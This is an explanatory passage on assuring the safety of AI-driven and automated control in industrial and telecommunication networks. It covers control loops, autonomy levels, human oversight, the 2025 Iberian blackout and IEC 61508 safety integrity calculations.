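# Safety assurance of autonomous decisions in networks that control physical systems

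## How networks control physical systems, and what it means to assure them

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. It runs refineries, waterworks, power stations, railways and the ventilation of large buildings, mostly without anyone watching each action. Safety assurance means giving good reason to believe that such a system will not hurt people, wreck equipment or damage its surroundings. Engineers have long-established ways of doing this for controllers whose rules they wrote themselves, but far fewer for software that learned its behaviour from data or that plans its own actions. Both kinds of software are now entering OT.

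### One control loop

In a chemical plant, steam might heat a liquid in a closed steel vessel. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with the set point, the pressure the operators want, and calculates how far the steam valve should be open. It sends that figure to a motor, which moves the valve. The pressure changes, and the sensor measures it again. This repeated cycle is called a control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023): a sensor, a controller, an actuator (the device that acts on the process, here the valve with its motor) and the process itself.

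The vessel runs in a closed loop, meaning the result of each action feeds back into the next. In an open loop, the valve would follow preset settings, such as half open from six in the morning, regardless of the pressure. In manual mode, a person would turn the valve.

A few short wires join the parts of a small machine, but on a larger site readings and commands travel as messages over a shared network, and a late, lost or forged message can upset the process as surely as a stuck valve. Control loops can also be layered. A second controller might keep the temperature of the finished product steady by adjusting the first controller's pressure set point. Operators can also change set points from screens in the control room. An operator or the second controller can therefore move the valve without commanding it directly, which matters a good deal when some of the decisions come from software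 that learned how to make them.

### The layers of an industrial site

Engineers usually sort a site's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process, using a scheme called the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, use the model in joint guidance with partners in five other countries to show where AI is already used or might be.

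| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and similar small computers | Light, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
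| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and archives of plant data | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | AI agents and large language models that improve workflows; analysis of plant data alongside IT data |

In these examples, a model's output directly controls equipment only at level 1. At levels 2 and 3 the output mostly goes to a person, and language models typically stay at the top level, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. This is the usual practice, but other arrangements are possible. The agencies also expect more devices to come with AI built in, some of it for modifying control. Set points pass down from loop to loop, so software at a high level can move a valve at the lowest level if the site lets the software's output become a set point. Assessing the risk therefore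 requires tracing where the output goes.

AI agents make that tracing harder. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes power and communication networks, describes a loop much like the one on the vessel: the agent observes, reasons, acts, updates its memory and repeats. But while the steam controller has one valve, an agent may have many tools, including databases, simulators and control commands. The survey warns that errors can accumulate from one round to the next and that some actions may have irreversible effects.

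### Plants, infrastructure and telecommunications

Inside a plant, an industrial control network connects the lower levels. A common arrangement is the distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends set points to controllers around a single site and each controller runs its own part of the process. This division limits the effects of a single fault.

A power grid or a railway is itself a network, with lines or tracks that stretch over great distances. Operators control it using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers readings from remote sites at a control centre and sends commands back. In NIST's railway example, the SCADA system collects the status of trains, signals and traction power from each section of line, and it can stop a train before it enters a section that is flooded or occupied by another train. Some field equipment can also act without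 a command from the centre. For example, a protective relay can disconnect a faulty power line based on its own local programming.

The telecommunication network carries the readings and commands by telephone line, fibre, radio or satellite. A disruption in this network can cause a blackout even if no electrical equipment has failed first. In an example from NIST, the microwave links that serve a power grid's SCADA system are disrupted, and the control centre can no longer monitor or command part of the grid. A large generating unit goes offline as a result, and a transmission substation loses power. The imbalance causes further failures across the grid, and the blackout reaches refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

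A telecommunication network is also a controlled system. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes how operators moved from watching alarms and changing settings by hand to using closed loops that monitor, analyse, plan and execute. In O-RAN, an open design for the radio part of a mobile network, one controller handles policy and longer-term optimisation, while a faster one runs small applications that adjust the radio network. Applications from different developers may work against each other. A poor decision by one of these loops usually slows data or drops a few calls. But if the same network carries commands to an electrical substation, a decision that saves energy at a radio mast could also delay a command, and the software at the mast may have no information about the substation.

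### Advice, fixed rules and autonomous decisions

The assurance a control loop needs depends heavily on who chooses the action. For example, when mobile service fails, thousands of phones repeatedly try to reconnect, and this "signalling storm" can overwhelm equipment that was working properly. Advisory software would warn the staff and suggest a limit on traffic, and a person would decide whether to apply it.

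*Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes two ways a network can handle a fault without a person. Under fixed rules, the network limits traffic as engineers configured it to, or switches to a standby path they defined beforehand. An autonomous system would compare actual traffic with its own forecast, detect a deviation before customers complained, estimate the likely impact and choose the traffic limit itself.

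ETSI distinguishes autonomy from automation mainly by the ability to adapt to circumstances that the designers did not foresee. If a customer reports stuttering video, a loop with fixed rules can deal with the problem when measurements show a fault on a particular path, but not when every measurement looks normal. In the second case, an autonomous system would reason about possible causes and then redesign the loop. The study concedes that autonomy is less predictable than automation, and the redesign makes assurance harder because what engineers had shown about the old loop may not be true of the new one.

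This test of autonomy is arguably too strict for questions of safety. A learned controller that was trained once and no longer changes would probably fail it, even though it opens and closes valves by a rule that no engineer wrote. It seems better to ask whether a person chose the action, either by writing the rule in advance or by approving the command at the time. If software chose the action and carried it out without such approval, the decision was autonomous, whether or not the software keeps learning.

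### Autonomy levels in telecommunications

The telecommunications industry grades networks by how much of their management is automated. ETSI's *Levels of autonomous network* (2024), a specification for 5G, divides network management into five tasks. Intent handling means turning a goal into detailed instructions and checking whether the network has met the goal. Awareness means collecting data, analysis means finding problems and possible remedies, decision means choosing what to do, and execution means doing it.

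| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

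Under a note to the specification, a human-reviewed decision takes precedence at every level over a conflicting one from the system. This is sensible, but it protects people only if a person reviews the system's decision before it takes effect.

TM Forum, the industry association that validates claims to have reached Level 4, applies the level to one job in one part of a network, not to the whole network (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). In June 2026 the Australian broadband company NBN Co earned a Level 4 validation for managing atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and slows its fixed wireless service, which covers 800,000 homes and businesses. According to Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, an AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and then generates and carries out a remedy, with automatic rollback and no human intervention "in the standard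 operational flow". By then TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators, although it places most operators between Levels 2 and 3 overall. Elsewhere, agents are still largely used to advise. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes them analysing data, identifying faults and recommending actions, with execution as the longer-term ambition.

Safety is not one of the five tasks in the grading. The level records only who does the work, so a Level 4 network could still do it dangerously. TM Forum has separately urged operators to limit the authority of AI agents and to verify what they do (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*).

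### Safety, security, reliability and trustworthiness

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly. On the steam vessel, it includes closing the valve when the pressure gets too high, but not the thickness of the steel. Security means protecting systems and information against unauthorised access, disruption and change. Reliability, as Al-Refai and colleagues use the word, means that a system behaves consistently within its intended operating conditions and fails rarely enough for its job.

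The vessel's controller can be safe, reliable or secure without being all three. Suppose it has held its set point for ten years without a fault, but the set point is higher than the ageing steel can bear. The controller is reliable, but the vessel is unsafe. Suppose the engineers then lower the set point and add an automatic shutdown that cuts off the steam at any flicker in the sensor reading. Nobody is harmed, but the plant hardly runs. (On a power grid, where hospitals depend on the supply, such frequent shutdowns would themselves be hazardous.) Suppose they fix that too, but leave the controller open to commands from any computer on the site. It now works safely and reliably only as long as nobody hostile or careless reaches the network. Better security would not have prevented the original mistake, because an authorised engineer could have made it over an authorised connection.

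Trustworthiness is a broader and looser term than safety. Al-Refai and colleagues divide it into safety, robustness and reliability, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security. ITU's *Autonomous networks* (2023), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists accountability, equitability, explainability, robustness and safety as its basic principles. The lists overlap only partly, so calling a system "trustworthy" is vague until someone specifies which properties the word covers. Both lists also require that people can find out what a system did and why. Safety alone doesn't ensure this, because an agent could always act safely without leaving a record that its operator could check.

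### Verification, validation and certification

Suppose the specification requires the vessel's controller to close the steam valve within two seconds of the pressure passing 8 bar. Verification means showing that the controller meets this specification. Engineers can analyse the program, feed it simulated readings and time the real valve.

Validation means showing that the controller and its specification meet the real need in real conditions. A chemist might point out that above a certain temperature the liquid generates its own heat, so the pressure keeps rising after the steam stops. The controller would then pass every test against its specification, but the vessel could still burst. The specification should also have required cooling or venting, and further verification would not have revealed that omission.

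Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a standard or a law. For the valve controller, an assessor might examine the specification, the analysis and the test records, and certify that it meets IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, at one of four safety integrity levels. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail. The certificate applies to a particular version and a stated use. It depends on the evidence the assessor saw, so if nobody had raised the chemistry, the assessor might have missed it too.

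All of this takes time, because people have to write the specification, run the tests, read the records and sign off. The control loop runs far faster and does not stop while they work. This matters little when an operator approves each action, because the action is not carried out until then. But an autonomous decision takes effect before anyone could examine it as the engineers examined the valve controller. Either the evidence for the decision must exist beforehand and still hold for the plant's current state, or the loop must include a check fast enough to stop a bad command.

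## How fast control acts, and where a person can still intervene

A check that takes one second is quick enough for a water tank that fills in an hour but far too slow for a short circuit on a power line. Before choosing an assurance method, engineers need to know how fast the equipment can become unsafe and how fast the people and devices monitoring it can respond.

The table below compares some typical times. The times for relays, plant controllers and certification are customary engineering values, which vary from site to site. Three others come from particular cases. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American power research institute EPRI, describes software that regularly recalculates a grid's risks for its operators. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues put people in charge of a simulated chemical plant and then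 made parts of it fail. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) gives the dates of an official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| What happens | How long it takes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A protection relay detects a fault and orders a disconnection | Tens of milliseconds, plus any deliberate delay | Customary value |
| The faster controller in an O-RAN mobile network completes a cycle | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | O-RAN design |
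| A controller in a process plant completes a cycle | Usually under a second, though the process may take minutes to respond | Customary value |
| The first reserve of power responds fully to a drop in grid frequency | 30 seconds | Rules for continental Europe |
| Control-room software updates its assessment of a grid's risks | Every 5 to 15 minutes | EPRI |
| An operator deals with a plant alarm | Minutes; up to 18 in the hardest simulated fault | Amazu and colleagues |
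| Engineers investigate a major failure | Just over 10 months | ENTSO-E |
| An assessor certifies a safety system | Months to years | Customary value |
| A standards body revises a standard | Years; ten between the first complete edition of IEC 61508 and the second | Publication dates |

Automatic devices do almost everything that has to happen within a minute. Operators can handle some alarms in time, while engineers, assessors and standards committees work on events that are long past or have yet to happen. A faster response is not always safer, because the deliberate delay in a relay lets a brief, harmless voltage spike pass without disconnecting a power station.

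### The time budget

An action prevents harm only if it takes effect before the plant crosses a safety limit. Any check on the action has to fit into the same interval:

*time to sense + time to decide + time to check + time to transmit + time to act < time until the plant crosses the limit*

Suppose a fault lets too much steam into the vessel from the earlier example. The pressure passes 8 bar and climbs by 0.2 bar every second. The steel can bear 9 bar, which leaves five seconds to stop the rise. The sensor needs 0.3 seconds to register the change, the controller 0.1 to select a response, a separate program 0.1 to check the command, the network 0.1 to carry the messages, and the valve 1.4 to close. The total is two seconds, as the specification required. Steam already in the pipe keeps raising the pressure for another half second, which counts toward the time to act because the danger lasts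 until the pressure stops rising. The pressure peaks at 8.5 bar, with 2.5 of the five seconds left. If an operator had to approve the command and took 20 seconds to read the screen and press a button, the approval would come at least 15 seconds too late.

Transmission time hardly changes on a dedicated wire, but on a shared network it can vary from one message to the next, because a message may wait behind other traffic or get lost and need sending again. The loop also uses the network twice, once for the reading and once for the command. The times to decide and to check can vary too, if the programs that do this share a computer with others or if an AI agent takes more steps on a hard problem than on an easy one. The valve's closing time depends mostly on its mechanics and changes slowly as the valve wears.

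The sum should therefore allow for rare long delays rather than use the average. Suppose one message in a million takes three seconds instead of a tenth of a second. A loop that sends ten messages a second would produce such a delay about once a day. It would usually do no harm, because the pressure would be steady. But a disturbance in the plant can also set off a burst of alarms and readings, so the longest delays may well come when the controller most needs prompt readings. Any threshold for overriding a command also has to allow for changes in the plant since a late reading was taken.

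The right-hand side of the condition can change too. If the operators run the vessel at 6 bar, a surge of steam takes longer to reach 9 bar, which leaves more time for every step in the loop. The lower pressure reduces production somewhat. Power grids have a similar trade-off between cost and time, and on one spring day in Spain there was very little time left to act.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

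The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E convened a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. The report concerns conventional automation and human operators, not AI, but a learned controller on that grid would have had just as little time to act.

The problem in the Iberian blackout was high voltage. Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a heavily loaded transmission line absorbs more reactive power than it produces, while a lightly loaded one produces more than it absorbs. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting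 shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power stations can also continuously adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants did not make that adjustment. Under the rules at the time, they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated. When a solar plant cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. According to Bialek, only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control that day, and few of them were in the south, where much of the wind and solar power was.

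The voltage had been growing more variable since about nine in the morning. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts that power then oscillated across the grid from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France responded by cutting exports and reconnecting transmission lines. The oscillations died down, but each line now carried less power, which pushed the voltage up. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the oscillations were making the voltage dip.

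The timeline below follows Power Magazine, except for the final entry, which comes from Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise at many points, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation |
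| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

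### Why manual action came too late

ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), reports that about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected at 12:32. The rest could have helped to lower the voltage, but an operator had to decide to connect each reactor and then switch it in by hand. Less than a minute passed between the first rise in voltage and the disconnection near Granada, and the last link to France was lost 27 seconds later. An engineer quoted by Science Media Centre España called the time needed to decide on and carry out manual switching "incompatible" with such fast events.

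The operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and the amount generators were supplying, pv magazine reports. Several conventional power stations were supplying less voltage support than expected under the rules. A faster switch would have let the operators act sooner, but they would still have had to work out that they needed to use it.

The operators did have more time earlier in the day. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, they switched off 17 shunt reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. Risk-assessment software that updates every five to fifteen minutes could not have kept up, because the grid would have changed again before the next result appeared. The same problem affects any check that takes longer than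 the interval between actions. EPRI does not know what tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

EPRI goes further in criticizing the operators, arguing that they could have moved to a more cautious way of running the grid after voltage trouble at around 10:30, for instance by starting fast-responding hydroelectric generators. Its criticism deserves some caution because Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with power plants on the Spanish grid, paid for the review. Bialek notes that Spain's regulator has since opened investigations into both the grid operator and power companies. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), maintains that it did not fail and that the panel found no conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout. However, the panel did not set out to assign responsibility, so its report can hardly settle that dispute.

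### How automatic actions made it worse

Overvoltage protection disconnects a generator or transformer before high voltage can damage it. In Spain, each disconnection also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more protection devices acted. A device protecting one transformer had no information about how disconnecting it would affect the next.

Some devices acted too soon. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements, and some plants disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in those few seconds. Better settings would have removed one known contribution to the cascade, but its exact size is unknown.

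Then the automatic load shedding started. When power stations fail, the grid's frequency drops, and load shedding disconnects customers to bring demand back into line with supply. The customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power. Bialek explains that disconnecting it raised the voltage still further, and more generators dropped out. Yet the panel found that the load-shedding schemes had worked as the rules required. The failure was in validation rather than verification, because the schemes' specification did not cover this kind of emergency.

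Automatic switching can also protect a grid. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 devices for controlling reactive power switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the coordinated response helped to prevent a collapse. No operator could have made 35 sensible switching decisions in that time. The Swedish devices were acting on the voltage of the grid, whereas the Spanish protection devices each protected a single piece of equipment.

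The panel's recommendations, all voluntary, address both problems. They include switching wind and solar plants to active voltage control, checking protection settings, helping small solar installations stay connected through short spikes, and updating emergency schemes to handle fast voltage changes. Power Magazine also lists automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes milder wording on that point, under which grid operators would analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate.

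Another recommendation is to keep Spain's 400 kV grid within the harmonised European range, which ends at 420 kV. Spain allowed it to reach 435 kV, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage, so the grid could be within its permitted range and about to lose them. The lower limit would restore some margin between normal operation and a cascade, giving every later response more time. The panel's simulations support the broader point that margin matters. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

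Changing the rules had been slow even before the blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the requirements. Eighteen months after the blackout, 15 GW of the 32.5 GW of renewable capacity able to provide voltage control had clearance to do so, according to Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026).

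### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

A person can supervise control software by approving its actions in advance, by interrupting them or by reviewing them afterwards.

Requiring a person's approval adds their thinking time to the time needed to act, so it works when the software looks far enough ahead. For example, GridOptions, a tool already in use in a grid control room, suggests ways to prevent overloaded power lines up to 24 hours in advance. It offers several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, so the operator can compare them rather than just approve one. With hours to spare, the operator can ask a colleague, run a simulation or reject all of the plans.

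Human intervention suits actions whose effects build up slowly and are easy to undo. If an agent in a mobile network sets a traffic limit too low, a technician might notice the complaints and restore the old limit a few minutes later. Disconnecting power stations can have effects that spread much faster and take longer to reverse. In Spain and Portugal, the cascade took seconds, but restoring supply took up to 16 hours. Intervention also requires a safe state to leave the system in. An operator can stop a conveyor belt and leave it stopped, but cannot pause a national grid while working out what went wrong.

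A review comes too late to change the event it examines. The Iberian panel met 16 times between May 2025 and March 2026, and its findings may prevent another blackout, but a badly designed controller could have repeated its mistake thousands of times in those ten months. Smaller reviews can be much quicker. The panel recommended that grid operators check every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, which would reveal faulty settings before they contribute to a cascade. Engineers could similarly review a learned controller's odd but harmless commands.

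Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, propose a related scheme for power grids, railways and air traffic. It describes three ways to divide the work:

- Under AI-assisted full human control, the software gathers information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action.
- In joint decision-making, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing.
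- Under full AI-based control, the software performs simple functions on its own, and the operator combines them to accomplish a task.

The framework does not recommend one arrangement for everything, and the right choice may change with the situation. GridOptions uses only the arrangement with full human control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to demonstrate reliability, robustness and explainability before anyone tries a more autonomous arrangement, and they note that it still needs a way to measure how uncertain its suggestions are. This gradual approach seems sensible for decisions made hours ahead. Full AI-based control is harder because, under the framework, the system should respond to a fault by falling back to a lower level of automation and letting a person intervene, which works only if the person has enough time to understand the fault. The paper is a proposal and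 reports no experiment showing that operators could make this change safely.

### Experiments with control-room operators

People who supervise automation may come to rely on it too much. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* describes an experiment in a simulated control room, where an AI system detected problems and recommended responses. The experiment showed that the system could improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. But their awareness of the situation might decline as they grew dependent on its guidance. That is a safety concern because they would be less ready to notice when the advice was bad.

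Amazu and colleagues used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 participants were mainly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff, and their average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

| Group | Filtering of less important alarms | Procedures on screen | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
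| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each addition was meant to make the operator's job easier, and the design allows comparison of the AI recommendations with simpler kinds of help. In one scenario, automatic pressure control in the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The hardest scenario combined a flood of alarms with a reactor at risk of overheating, and participants had to keep the reactor under control until the test ended at 18 minutes.

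In the simulator study, some measures of the kind a plant ordinarily records helped to predict which participants would cope. The simulator logged such things as how soon participants switched to manual control, how many screens they opened and which alarms they silenced. A real plant could perhaps use these records to notice that an operator was struggling and send help, without asking anyone to wear an eye tracker. But most of the participants were students, and an operator with 20 years' experience might have good reasons for opening fewer screens.

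Experienced operators are harder to recruit. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* observed three operators over four days, in eight sessions of about an hour. One had worked in control rooms for less than a year, another for 15 years and the third for nearly 30. The observations give a realistic picture of the work, but three people are too few to show how experience affects it. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* used a replica control room with 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors, but tested participants one at a time because of COVID restrictions. The experiment therefore left out one of the ordinary defences against over-reliance, a colleague who can question a doubtful recommendation.

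Laboratory tasks give researchers more control over conditions but are less realistic. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with the help of an alarm system. The experiment varied how well the alarm system could tell good products from faulty ones and whether participants learned after each decision if they had been right. Such feedback is scarce in a control room, where an operator who accepts a recommendation may never find out what would have happened otherwise. Participants also had up to 20 seconds for each picture, whereas in Spain only eight seconds passed between the losses near Badajoz and the disconnection of the last link to France.

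Better displays can shorten the time an operator needs to respond. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* describes a trial on realistic training simulators that timed how long operators took to detect, locate and solve a problem. Operators whose screens were designed to improve awareness of the plant did better than those with a high-quality traditional display. Such screens are useful when a fault unfolds over several minutes, but no screen will enable a person to diagnose a problem on a grid in two seconds.

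None of these experiments, which lasted a few hours or days, could show whether operators lose their skills over months or years of supervising software. They may, because someone who seldom controls a plant by hand gets little practice, yet that person has to take over when a problem arises that the automation cannot handle. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list loss of skill among the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. The short-term gains from decision support are therefore better established than the long-term harms.

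Operators' skills can also become outdated as the grid changes. EPRI points out that experienced grid operators trained on a system dominated by large spinning generators, and that wind, solar and battery equipment now responds in ways many training simulators cannot reproduce. Regular practice on an outdated simulator would maintain operators' existing skills but do little to build the new ones they need. Europe has no common requirement for training and certifying grid operators, though North America does.

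### Whether a person in the loop makes a difference

The case for keeping a person in the loop is that people can notice things the designers left out. On the morning of the blackout, Spanish grid operators were discussing the shortage of generators that could control voltage in the south, according to recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI. They had identified the weakness before it brought down the grid, though no alarm had been designed for that exact sequence of events. People also led the restoration, which involved restarting power stations, joining separate parts of the grid and trying again when several attempts failed. Government agencies also advise operators of critical systems to keep a human in the loop.

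The opposing case is that the person's role may be nominal. Nobody could have weighed the evidence and approved each disconnection between 12:33:16 and 12:33:24. An operator could only have allowed them all or blocked them all, and neither would be supervision. Even with more time, the operator may depend on the same software for both the facts and the recommendation, and after a thousand good recommendations may be tempted to accept the next one without much thought. If the company then holds the operator responsible for the result, it is blaming someone who had little control over the decision.

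The second argument is convincing for decisions that take seconds, but people can still help if they decide earlier. In Spain, they could still have arranged for more generators to control the voltage that morning, or even the day before. The recordings suggest why noticing the problem was not enough. The operators spoke of the market's merit order, which ranks power stations by price, as a limit on getting more support in the south. It is unclear whether they believed they were allowed to depart from it. Supervisors need the authority to spend money on avoiding a danger as well as the ability to see it.

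After 12:32:57, only automatic equipment could have acted in time. People would have had to decide months beforehand how that equipment should respond to rising voltage and which disconnections it should prevent.

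## Setting safety requirements for a learned controller

Engineers who decide how automatic equipment should respond to an emergency must also decide how often it may fail. IEC 61508 provides the usual method for setting this limit. The current edition dates from 2010, when nearly all control software followed rules written by engineers. Using a learned controller can make the limit on failures much stricter, even if the controller plays no part in protecting the plant.

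### From a hazard to a failure rate

In a hazard analysis, people who know the plant go through the design and ask what would happen if the pressure, flow or temperature in each pipe and vessel went too high or too low. One hazard is that the steam vessel in the earlier examples could burst.

The team then looks for ways to reduce the risk. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) gives the order of preference under IEC 61508 as safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The first choice for the vessel would be a steam supply too weak to burst it. If that is impractical, the owner can fit protective devices, which include electronic safety functions, before relying on a warning sign.

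To find out how reliable a safety function must be, the team estimates how often dangerous demands arise. A demand is an occasion on which the vessel would burst unless something intervened. The team then gives credit for each independent layer of protection:

*accidents per year = demands per year × chance that one layer fails × chance that the next layer fails × …*

The owner or a regulator decides what accident rate is tolerable. The safety function has to supply whatever risk reduction the other layers do not, and IEC 61508 sorts the result into one of four SILs:

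| SIL | Chance of failing on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

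The chance of failing on demand applies to functions that the plant needs at most once a year, and the hourly failure rate applies to those it needs more often or all the time, such as railway signalling.

Some teams use categories instead of multiplying probabilities. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), functional safety standards define risk parameters, such as how severe an injury could be, and assign a SIL to each combination of values. Using categories is quicker, but it can hide the effect of a change in the demand rate, which matters a great deal in the next example.

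### A worked example

Suppose the vessel's owner will tolerate a burst rate of 5 in a million per year. Control faults and other disturbances cause 0.1 dangerous demands per year. The vessel has a spring-loaded relief valve that opens by itself at high pressure and fails once in 100 demands. With the relief valve alone, the vessel would burst 0.001 times a year, which is 200 times the tolerable rate.

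The owner therefore adds a safety function, with its own pressure sensor, its own logic unit and a separate valve to shut off the steam. The highest tolerable chance that it fails on demand is:

*0.000005 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.005*

That is 5 failures in 1,000 demands, within SIL 2.

Now suppose the owner replaces the ordinary controller with a learned one, which saves energy by running the vessel closer to its limits. Dangerous demands rise to one a year, and the sum becomes:

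*0.000005 ÷ (1 × 0.01) = 0.0005*

The safety function must now fail no more than 5 times in 10,000 demands, which is SIL 3. If the owner kept the old safety function, the expected burst rate would be ten times the tolerable rate. The learned controller is not a safety function, so an assessor who looked only at the safety function would find that function unchanged. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* recommends assessing every function of a machine because a malfunction outside the protective equipment can also be dangerous.

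The stricter figure has practical costs. A valve that sticks open gives no sign of it until a test or a real demand, so its average chance of failure depends on how often someone tests it:

*chance of failure on demand ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2*

A valve that sticks once in 100 years and is tested yearly therefore fails about 5 times in 1,000 demands. (This ignores failures of the sensor and logic unit.) To reach 5 in 10,000, the owner could either test the valve every five weeks, perhaps stopping production each time, or fit a second valve in the same steam pipe. If the valves failed independently, both would fail in about 3 of every 100,000 demands. But if one failure in 20 came from a cause that affected both, such as dirt in the steam, the figure would be closer to 3 in 10,000.

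Bringing the demand rate back down may be cheaper, for instance by lowering the set point or limiting how far and how fast the learned controller can open its valve. But this would give up some of the energy savings that justified the new controller.

### Two weak points in the calculation

Engineers might estimate the old controller's demand rate from years of plant records, but a new learned controller has none. Under IEC 61511, which *AI at work* (2021) describes as the counterpart of IEC 61508 for process plants, engineers cannot claim that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. This limit is close to the 0.1 demands per year in the example. It stops engineers from being too optimistic about a good controller, but it doesn't ensure that a learned one will do as well. Simulation may help estimate the learned controller's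 demand rate, as may failure-free operation, but only over a very large number of hours.

The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose the learned controller and the safety function share a pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller keeps adding steam to raise the pressure, while the safety function detects nothing wrong. This single fault both creates the need for the safety function and disables it, leaving only the relief valve. If such a fault happened once in 1,000 years, the expected burst rate from that fault alone would be 10 in a million per year, twice the tolerable total. A separate sensor is a cheap remedy, provided it isn't connected through the same small pipe, which could block.

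### Faults of design

Engineers can measure the rates at which valves stick and sensors wear out. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a shutdown program will cause the same failure every time the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, which people can remove only by changing the design or the way they make, operate or document the system.

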